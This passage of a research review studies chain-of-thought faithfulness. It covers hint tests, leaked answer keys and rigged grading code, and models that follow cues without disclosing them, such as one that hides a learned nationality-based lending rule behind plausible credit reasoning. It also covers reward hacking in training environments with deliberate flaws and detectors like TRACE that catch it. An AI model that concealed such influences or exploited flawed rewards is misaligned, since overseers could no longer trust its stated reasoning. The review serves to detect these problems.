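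The researchers then gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it, which helped preserve the agreement. Problems arose when they also tried to make the model more resistant to misleading text by adding a caption or an opening line of reasoning, which could be right or wrong, to 40% of the training questions. With the ordinary reward, these additions had made the model better at ignoring false captions, though consistency still declined. With the consistency reward, the model learned to rely on the cases where the added text was right, rather than to tell good text from bad, because following correct text is an easy way to be both correct and consistent.

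In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) found a similar decline in text-only models. They compared versions of the same model released at different stages of training, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models. They started the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for an answer it had not originally favoured. They counted a response as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer, and if the model explained any switch of sides both in that response and in its original one.

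| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Part of the drop could come from models getting better at spotting the flaw, saying so and keeping their original answer. The scoring rule counts this as unfaithful because the planted argument changed nothing. But across the 12 models in their main comparison, Han and colleagues found that failures came more often from unexplained switches than from a lack of influence. They suggest that SFT rewards text that is coherent throughout, while outcome rewards depend only on the format and the answer.

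### Comparing finished models

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared eight already-trained models from different developers, asking each for an answer before and after reasoning. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests, science and short mysteries. Three models had ordinary instruction training, two had reinforcement learning for reasoning, and three were distilled from DeepSeek R1, using SFT to imitate its output. The distilled models changed their answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the models with reinforcement learning.

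The models also differed greatly in how well they could answer without reasoning, so the results don't establish that imitation, but not reinforcement learning, makes models rely on their reasoning. The table compares three 32-billion-parameter models on common-sense questions and on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test.

| Model | Common sense, without → with reasoning | Logic puzzles, without → with reasoning |
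|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 84% → 87% | 40% → 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% |

Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's score by 53 points on the logic puzzles but barely at all on common-sense questions, so an average over all tasks hides how much the model relies on reasoning when a question requires it. The distilled model scored at about chance on common-sense questions unless it could reason. On some tests, the smaller distilled models scored below chance without reasoning, which suggests that having to answer immediately disrupted them. They may therefore have changed their answers often partly because their first answers were poor.

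Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked each model's confidence in its final answer as the reasoning progressed. Confidence often jumped near the end in the distilled models, while in the instruction-tuned models it usually stayed flat except on hard science questions. When a planted cue had changed the answer, two of the distilled models often reasoned their way towards the cued option without mentioning the cue. The models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes acknowledged the cue even though they had been confident in the cued option from the start.

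Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, draw the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and asked for the answer again. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time on both film reviews and school mathematics. For two models named after DeepSeek R1, the figures were 36% to 40% on reviews and over 90% on mathematics. For GPT-5.4, they were 0.1% on reviews and 9% on mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

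The comparison shows only a correlation, and its grouping of the models is doubtful. The two R1 models are distilled versions, trained by SFT on R1's output. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty placed it among the models without reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in the tests, so it can't count as evidence for their explanation. Nemotron-Ultra, in the same group, scored 89% on mathematics. Several of the "general-purpose" models have probably had reinforcement learning too. The models also differ in size, data and the number of sentences they write.

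Another problem with the o4-mini result is that the 88% may be inflated. When the researchers gave the model a film review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict, positive or negative, only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing would have matched the verdict half the time, so many of the model's responses probably contained no readable answer. If the scoring counted these as changed answers, it would have lowered the 1.6% figure and raised the 88%.

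### What could reconcile the findings

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The puzzle experiments measured how much answers depended on the reasoning, the hint experiments measured whether models disclosed the hints, and the vision-language study measured whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. One training run could raise some of these measures and lower others. For example, a model that pays more attention to the prompt might mention hints more often and depend less on its own reasoning, which would make the reasoning more monitorable but less causally important.

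The tasks matter at least as much. Reliance on reasoning grew on the hard MATH problems, where the model started at 11%, but was low on puzzles that the model learned equally well by answering immediately. Consistency declined on image questions where reasoning barely affected accuracy. Each result fits how much reasoning could help on the task, although the studies did not vary this while holding everything else fixed.

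The starting model could explain more of the difference. Yu and colleagues began with models that often wrote vague plans, so reinforcement learning had little good reasoning to strengthen until the researchers supplied examples. Xiong and colleagues used models that could already reason at length, and training could make that reasoning more regular.

Knowing the starting model isn't enough to tell whether SFT before reinforcement learning protects faithfulness, though. In the puzzle experiments, models that had SFT first ended with much higher scores than models that went straight to reinforcement learning. In MiMo-7B, the version with both stages scored 12 points lower than the version with reinforcement learning alone. The puzzle study used a few solutions chosen for their clarity, and tested the model on the same kinds of puzzle by cutting its reasoning short. Han and colleagues tested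 developers' full training stages on a wide range of tasks by planting errors in the reasoning. A short SFT stage may therefore teach a model to work through its reasoning without teaching it to respond openly when that reasoning contains a mistake.

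## How often reasoning models mention the hints they use

Xiong and colleagues planted hints in questions while training small models and measured how often the models disclosed using them. Most evidence on larger models comes from similar tests on models that developers had already released. These tests estimate how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer, but they are much less useful for identifying which part of training is responsible for that rate.

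### The hint test

Researchers at Anthropic set the usual form of the test in 2025:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Estimate how many of those answers would have moved anyway, since models don't always answer a question the same way twice.
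5. Have another model, the judge, decide whether the reasoning mentions the hint and uses it to reach the answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. When a hint is added, 68 answers stay the same, 24 move to the hinted option and 8 move to one of the other two. The hint gives the model no reason to choose those other two, so the 8 moves show how often answers change by chance, about 4 times per option. If chance moves to the hinted option are equally common, the hint caused about 20 of the 24 moves. The judge finds that the reasoning mentions the hint in 14 of the 24 cases and also uses it in 10 of those.

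follow rate = 24 ÷ 100 = 24%

acknowledgement rate, uncorrected = 10 ÷ 24 = 42%

acknowledgement rate, corrected for chance = 10 ÷ (24 − 4) = 50%

corrected rate if any mention counts = 14 ÷ (24 − 4) = 70%

The same 100 responses therefore give a rate of 42%, 50% or 70%, depending on the scoring rule.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) put a wrong answer in the metadata around science questions as a hint. Across eleven models, they found no significant correlation between how often a model followed the hint and how often it mentioned it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was about average at mentioning it. GPT-5.5 followed it only moderately often and was the least likely to mention it.

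### Correct hints and wrong hints

A 2026 replication of the Anthropic study covered thirty models: ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight ones. An automated research system ran the experiments, which people had designed. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. There were six hints:

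- the user's opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer, written into the conversation as if the model had given it
- a black square next to the correct option in ten examples, and next to the hinted option in the real question
- a metadata block containing an answer key
- a piece of grading code that accepts only the hinted option
- a statement that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer and may decide whether to use it

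The models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones. But all thirty acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. When a hint is correct, the model can mention it and then give a sound argument for the same option, so a judge can't easily tell whether the model needed the hint. Counting any mention as an acknowledgement reduced the median gap to 21 points.

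Models also sometimes correct their own mistakes without a hint. Because a hint has to point away from the model's first answer, a correct hint counts only on questions the model first got wrong. When the researchers asked such questions again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. If the model would have changed its answer anyway, it has no influence from the hint to acknowledge. The usual correction for chance misses many of these cases because it assumes that stray answers spread evenly over the options, but self-corrections concentrate on the correct one. The researchers therefore asked each question several times without a hint and dropped any that the model ever got right, about 41% of them. The median gap on the remaining questions was 19 points.

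The researchers made these two adjustments separately, so the gap might be smaller with both. The results for correct hints are also noisy, since most models had fewer than 100 eligible questions in each set. But the gap persisted in all thirty models under each adjustment, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of scoring or sampling.

A likely explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the model has to resolve the conflict in its reasoning. With a correct hint, the model can find a good argument for the hinted option and stop there. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) reports results that partly fit this explanation. It tested two models without special reasoning training on 100 problems from each of four sets, none of them multiple-choice. The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned a hint in which a professor stated the answer.

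| Problems | GPT-4o, correct hint → wrong hint | Gemini 2 Flash, correct hint → wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 4% → 2% | 0% → 26% |
| MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) | 0% → 1% | 2% → 48% |
| GSM-Hard (school mathematics) | 0% → 0% | 11% → 63% |
| UniADILR (logic) | 17% → 40% | 35% → 47% |

Gemini mentioned wrong hints much more often on the mathematics problems, while GPT-4o rarely mentioned either kind of hint. These percentages appear to cover all responses in the required format, including those where the hint changed nothing. On MATH-500, the wrong hint lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 92% to 88%, so most of its mentions of wrong hints there probably came from responses that rejected the hint.

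The clearest case in *Unspoken Hints* of a model using a hint without mentioning it involved an answer labelled as restricted data. When that answer was correct, GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME rose from 18% to 71%, but it mentioned the hint in only 3% of responses. Responses that mentioned the hint can therefore account for at most about 3 points of the 53-point gain. By contrast, when the hint was an arithmetic expression from a professor that the model had to evaluate, Gemini mentioned it in 87% of responses on MATH-500.

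*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 showed an even larger difference, acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most hint tests use only wrong hints, so their acknowledgement rates are probably higher than the rates for shortcuts that work, such as reading the right answer from a leaked key.

### Do newer models still use hints?

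Anthropic had suggested that the test was becoming less useful. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (the safety report published with the models in May 2025), it wrote that Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models and "in some settings essentially not at all". In the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 later that year, it said it had no workable test of faithfulness because recent models rarely showed the behaviour that the old tests relied on.

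The replication found that every Claude model still followed hints, though the newer ones followed them less than the models in the original study. The type of hint explains some of the disagreement. When the hint was wrong, the user's opinion had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but the black square changed its answer on 24% of eligible questions, and the leaked grading code had the largest effect. The more recent Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often of the Claude models tested. The test therefore still works on these models, as long as it uses hints they respond to.

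OpenAI's models became less likely to acknowledge hints over time. GPT-5 acknowledged them fairly often. The GPT-5.6 models, the newest in the replication, rarely did, although they followed wrong hints more often than most other models. Dhoot and colleagues' result for GPT-5.5 is consistent with this trend.

But the replication had only a summary of the reasoning for every GPT and Gemini model and for the newer Claude models. A summary can leave out a hint that the full text mentions. The decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 could therefore come from the models, from a change in how OpenAI summarises their reasoning, or from both. Comparing correct and wrong hints within one model is safer, because the same kind of summary covers both.

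### Which hints go unmentioned

Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can read their full reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young gave twelve such models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows acknowledgement rates for the five hints that added text to the question. "Keywords plus judges" means that a program first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and three language models then voted on any reasoning without a match.

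| Hint | Answers moved | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords plus judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

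By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models least often mentioned hints that appealed to their own earlier answer or to an expert. Young had expected them to hide the metadata and grading hints most. Young suggests that deferring to others conflicts with training for independent reasoning, while safety training encourages models to mention stolen answers and rigged grading. The wording of the hints could also explain some of the difference, because the unauthorised-access hint told the model to use the information, which gave it an obvious reason to mention the hint.

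The measured acknowledgement rate for the earlier-answer hint is probably too low, because Young did not correct for answers that would have changed without the hint. Each hint had 5,976 trials, so if 2% of answers changed to the hinted option by chance, the hint did not cause about 120 of the 650 changes. The acknowledgement rate would then be about 44%, still the lowest in the Claude Sonnet 4 column. The replication also found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never acknowledged this kind of hint.

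Young's study of visible answers, described earlier, found that when a model's reasoning mentions a hint, the answer shown to the user often does not. The share of cases with hint-related words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Such words appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases.

Much of this difference arose because the instructions asked for exactly one option and many models replied with a single letter, which left no room to mention the hint. GPT-OSS-120B did this in nearly all cases where it followed the grading hint. Other answers are harder to excuse. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek R1's reasoning supported option B, but the model answered D, as the hint suggested. It then told the user that diabetes dilutes the urine and so prevents mineral deposits, an argument that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

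### When judges disagree

The two columns of acknowledgement rates in the table come from two methods of scoring the same responses. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared these methods with a third that used keywords alone. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses, 74.4% with keywords alone and 82.6% with keywords plus judges.

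The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion hint. Keywords plus judges found an acknowledgement in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 found none, and the reverse happened twice. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06 for this hint and 0.42 for the grading hint.

In a typical disputed response, the reasoning model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the response presents the professor's view as incidental. The reasoning model had chosen a different option without the hint, so the response probably misdescribes how it reached B, which favours Claude Sonnet 4's stricter classification. The mention is still useful to someone who only wants to know which outside influences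 might have affected the answer.

Model rankings also depend on this choice of method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under keywords plus judges but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

Published figures for DeepSeek R1 vary even more. Young cites an acknowledgement rate of 39% from the Anthropic study, but obtained 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 94.8% with keywords plus judges. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The 2026 replication did not reproduce the Anthropic result even though it used the original hints. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the Anthropic study, and the researchers could not explain why, even after checking a sample of the questions on a second hosting service. R1's measured acknowledgement rate was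 also much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate was close to the original figure.

One disputed transcript shows how difficult the judgement can be. In the question, an 87-year-old woman who is mentally competent and not depressed refuses insulin. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly favoured option C, to offer insulin but let her refuse it, and noted several times that the leaked grading code accepted only B, a court order for a guardian. R1 chose C at the end of its reasoning, but then answered B with a new argument. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning cited the code and otherwise supported C. Claude 3 Opus did not, because the reasoning argued against relying on the code.

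Most of these tests also use only one response per question. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for the small model Gemma-3-4B was close to 90% with 16 responses. They take this as support for their view that many responses that omit the hint are merely incomplete. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and someone who reads a single response would usually miss the hint's influence. For hints in the form of metadata or black squares, extra responses barely raised the chance of a mention.

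### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Because the judge and the hints affect the result so much, the most useful comparisons keep both fixed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) does this for three early reasoning models and several ordinary ones. Its judge accepted an acknowledgement only if the response suggested that the model would have chosen differently without the hint. The table shows acknowledgement rates for four of the seven kinds of hint.

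| Hint | Best ordinary model | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A black square beside one option | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| A long argument for one option | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

When the user simply asked "Are you sure?", models changed their answers but almost never gave the question as the reason.

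The reasoning models often wrote two to five times as much as the ordinary models, so they might have mentioned more hints because they mentioned more of everything. Chua and Evans also checked how often models claimed that a hint had influenced them when it had not changed their answer. The reasoning models still scored higher after accounting for these false claims. Asking the ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not significantly improve their scores.

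Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from what training rewarded. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with rewards for correct answers, whereas developers of ordinary models often used a reward model, which scores the whole response. To see how a reward model might score acknowledgements, the researchers had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the hint. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response without the acknowledgement higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which reasoning model had written the pair. Always choosing the shorter response would have selected the one without the acknowledgement even more often, 69% to 82% of the time.

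Chua and Evans acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence. They used GPT-4o in place of reward models they could not access, and they did not train a model on its ratings.

### What released models can show about training

Young concludes in *Lie to Me* that training predicts how often models acknowledge hints better than size does. Size accounted for only about 7% of the variation among the twelve models. But the study had no comparable measure of training, and all twelve models had gone through some form of reinforcement learning. Part of Young's evidence is that newer models scored higher than older ones from the same developer. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points above R1. But the newer and older models differ in many ways besides their training method.

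Another of Young's comparisons fits the conclusion even less well. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 81.0% and OLMo-3-7B scored 56.9%, but these models had broadly similar training and differ most obviously in size. Scoring with keywords plus judges reversed their order, with the 7B model at 80.2% and the 32B model at 71.9%.

Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base model. R1 acknowledged the professor's opinion 59% of the time and V3 only 7%. The difference must therefore come from something DeepSeek did after pretraining, but the cause could be the examples, the rewards or the greater length of R1's reasoning.

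The other comparison involves Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The ordinary model acknowledged the professor's opinion almost 0% of the time, while one that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate R1's reasoning acknowledged it 48% of the time. Imitation can evidently teach a model to disclose some hints without any reinforcement learning on that model. The disclosure transferred unevenly, though, as the fine-tuned model acknowledged the black square only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for R1.

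Comparing successive versions of one model gives more direct evidence about individual stages of training. Dhoot and colleagues did this for OLMo-3-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They used 100 questions that every version could usually answer correctly, with 20 responses to each question.

| Stage | Following the hint | Mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rose to its highest level | Most open |
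| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Fell | Less open |
| RLVR | Fell further | No significant change |

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better-rated one. The transcripts changed after this stage in a way that matches the figures. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After DPO, it more often reworked its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then presented that answer as its own conclusion.

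On this evidence, outcome-only reinforcement learning neither caused the drop in disclosure nor reversed it. The result fits Chua and Evans's suspicion that rewarding whole responses discourages disclosure, since DPO also compares whole responses. But the evidence comes from one family of models, trained on one set of data with the stages in one order. The later versions also followed fewer hints, so their disclosure rates are based on a smaller and different group of responses. The hints that still work on a more resistant model may be the ones that are easiest to justify.

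*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour, and found a more favourable trend in the same family. The score generally rose through the later stages and peaked at 34.3% after extended RLVR on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The two findings are compatible because explanations can become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour in general while still omitting a particular hint.

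## Shortcuts that training itself rewards

The models in the hint tests already tended to defer to a professor or copy an answer key, though nobody had trained them to follow those particular hints. Reinforcement learning can create new such tendencies. If a cue in the prompt predicts which answer will be rewarded, following the cue earns at least as much reward as solving the problem and is usually easier, so training makes the model follow the cue more often. This is reward hacking when the cue works only because of a flaw in the scoring. The flaw may be in the data, for example when prompts leak the answer, or in the program that checks the answers.

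When training rewards a model for using a cue, that cue can come to determine nearly all of its answers, whereas a hint that appears only at test time changes some of them. It therefore matters more whether the model's reasoning reveals its use of the cue.

### Why following can grow without mentioning

Suppose a model follows a cue in 50 of 100 responses and mentions it in 4 of those 50. Outcome-only training gives all 50 the same reward. If training makes them all more common by the same proportion, the model will eventually follow the cue in all 100 responses and mention it in 8. The acknowledgement rate stays at 8%, but the share of responses that follow the cue without mentioning it rises from 46% to 92%.

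The acknowledgement rate would rise if writing about the cue made the model more likely to follow it, because responses that mention the cue would then earn more reward on average. The rate would fall if writing about the cue made the model more likely to resist it. If the model never mentions the cue, training has no mentions to reinforce.

Other parts of training may also discourage a model from mentioning a shortcut. The usual penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model is large for a sentence that the earlier version would almost never have written, but usually much smaller for a change to a one-word answer. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Black and colleagues (2026) found such penalties causing unfaithful reasoning in models that learned to exploit programming tasks. A reward model that scores the whole response can have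 a similar effect. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov showed that training on human-style preferences can make explanations less faithful, because the reward model also scores how appropriate the explanation looks.

### A lending rule that the model never stated

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model states a rule that reinforcement learning has taught it. They generated descriptions of applicants for a $5,000 loan, giving each person's age, gender, nationality, education, job, income and expenses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, had to assess whether the applicant would repay, write out its reasoning, and recommend "approve" or "reject". It earned most of its reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and a smaller part for using the right format.

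The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it summarized the application.

Instead, the model wrote ordinary-looking credit assessments that favoured Canadians over Americans. In one pair of applications, both men were 65-year-old administrators who spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called the loan small compared with the Canadian's income and his deficit a minor concern, but it called the same loan a significant portion of the American's income and his risk of default relatively high.

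The researchers then took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model's decision therefore depended heavily on its written reasoning, although the reasoning did not disclose what had shaped it. A test that measured only whether the decision depended on the reasoning would have missed this omission.

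A commenter on the post doubted that this dependence would last. The commenter suggested that the model has already decided when it starts to write and that its reasoning is just a convenient copy of the decision, so longer or noisier training would teach it to read the nationality straight from the prompt. The main run lasted at most 300 steps, so it doesn't show whether the dependence would last. In a follow-up, the researchers let the model add to the old reasoning before deciding, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% stayed the same.

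A chat model's earlier training may discourage it from citing nationality as a reason to refuse a loan. Arditi and colleagues therefore also rewarded rules based on other attributes, including age, education and occupation. The model learned almost all of these rules too, and how often it cited the attribute as a reason changed only modestly. The rate tended to rise when citing the attribute had been associated with correct answers before training, and to fall when it had been associated with wrong ones, as would be expected when training rewards correct answers.

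An explanation could mislead even when it mentioned the factors behind the decision. One rule was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned. The model often discussed income and expenses, so the judge counted many acknowledgements. But it described a surplus of $90 as too small to support a loan and a deficit of $940 as insignificant, which hid that it was favoring applicants with deficits. The researchers call their work preliminary, and they tested only one model, which had no special training in long reasoning.

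A learned shortcut can also leave the reasoning intact and affect only the answer. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice school mathematics in which the correct option was always A, then shuffled the options for the test. In 66% of cases, according to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option although its reasoning supported the correct one, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. Always choosing A would produce at most about 75% such mismatches, even with perfect reasoning, so the model could evidently still do most of the mathematics. An automatic check of the final number in the reasoning put the rate at only 19%. The shortcut largely failed to affect Qwen2.5-14B, for which the judge model's figure was 5%. A reader could catch this shortcut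 by comparing the reasoning with the answer, but that would not reveal the problem in the loan decisions.

### Teaching a model to admit a cue's influence

If reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already writes, developers could teach it to acknowledge cues beforehand. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this verbalization fine-tuning. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice exam questions:

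1. They found questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer without an acknowledgement.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 took the reasoning that the model had written without the cue and edited it lightly, so that it named the cue as the reason for the new answer.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the edited texts, together with examples in which the cue had made no difference.
4. They ran reinforcement learning in which 90% of the questions contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. The other questions had no cue and rewarded the correct answer.

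The fine-tuning used only two cues, a black square beside an option and a wrong answer inserted as the model's own. Reinforcement learning added five more, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. The main measure was how often the model followed a cue without acknowledging it:

undetected share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

For comparison, the researchers tried consistency training, which teaches a model to write the same reasoning with a cue as without it. The table shows results for the five cues that were absent from both kinds of fine-tuning.

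| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Acknowledgement rate, before → after reinforcement learning | Undetected share, before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues more than 99% of the time. Verbalization fine-tuning made the shortcut visible but did not prevent it. In the model with no fine-tuning, the acknowledgement rate hardly changed while following became nearly universal, much as in the example of 100 responses. Consistency training gave the best result before reinforcement learning but the worst afterwards. It had made the model less likely to mention cues, and the flawed reward then taught the model to follow them.

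Rewarding all cue-following responses equally would have left the rate at 43%, so it doesn't explain the rise to 94%. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already writes about cues can learn to exploit them more easily by reasoning about them in the text.

Verbalization fine-tuning also helped with cues that reinforcement learning had not rewarded. When the researchers left three cues out of the reinforcement learning stage, the models still learned to follow them about 70% of the time. The undetected share was 15% with verbalization fine-tuning, 63% without fine-tuning and 66% with consistency training.

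### A report or a stock phrase

A model could learn to write "I notice a hint" regardless of why it chose its answer. To check for this, Turpin and colleagues also measured how often the model claimed an influence that wasn't there. Before reinforcement learning, the model avoided such false claims 97% of the time on the new cues, so it was not just claiming an influence every time.

Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error in one score. It averages the share of influenced answers for which the model acknowledges the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers for which it claims none. Guessing scores 50%. The fine-tuned model started at 68%, peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning and later fell to 57%, by which time it was claiming an influence in almost every response.

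The acknowledgements also became less informative after reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, most had named both the hinted option and the one the model would otherwise have chosen. After reinforcement learning, a typical one named only the hinted option: "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The model even made such acknowledgements on questions without a cue. On one economics question, it wrote that its "data" indicated an answer about interest rates, although the prompt contained no data.

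The early results are reasonable evidence that the model learned to report real influences, but its later admissions look more like a stock phrase. The training set-up encouraged this change. Once the model follows every cue, it can admit an influence every time and always be right on the cued questions, and the reward does not discourage false admissions on other questions. Turpin and colleagues suspect that a more realistic mixture of tasks would prevent the problem, but they did not test one.

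### How early the answer is fixed

Another approach works even if the model's reasoning never mentions the shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a shortcut usually takes less work than the real task. A model that uses one should therefore be able to earn the reward after writing very little of its reasoning. Their method, TRACE, adapts the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues by recording the average reward at each cut and using the area under the resulting curve as the score.

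If the average reward is 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, the area under the reward curve is 0.975. If the rewards at the same five points are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the area is 0.325. TRACE uses this area as a response's score and flags the response if the score is higher than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained models in environments with deliberate flaws. In one, each math problem began with its answer, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker also accepted any negative number. To identify when a model had used a shortcut, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or re-marked the response using a checker without the flaw, and saw whether the model still succeeded.

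One problem, numbered 0, asked how many carrots a horse could earn on a chessboard. The model calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126 in rent, leaving 2. It then considered whether the route was possible and decided that it was, but concluded that the horse could earn at most 0. In another response, with the negative-number flaw, the reasoning reached 22 but the final answer was −22.

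Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of shortcuts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

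Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as the reader. They also tested a faster method that needs no repeated sampling or checker. It makes the model start an answer after each step and measures how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Shortcut | Reader | TRACE | Faster method |
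|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| Professor's hint, at test time only | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Answer disguised as a problem number, in training | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checker also accepts multiples of 5, in training | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **Code** | | | |
| Professor's hint, at test time only | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Solution at the start of the prompt, in training | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
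| Checker also accepts anything containing "2", in training | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

TRACE had a large advantage for shortcuts that training had rewarded, but almost none for this model when the hint appeared only at test time. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the thresholds for TRACE and for their own method. The lower scores are also less impressive than they look, because flagging every response would score 0.67 if half the responses used a shortcut.

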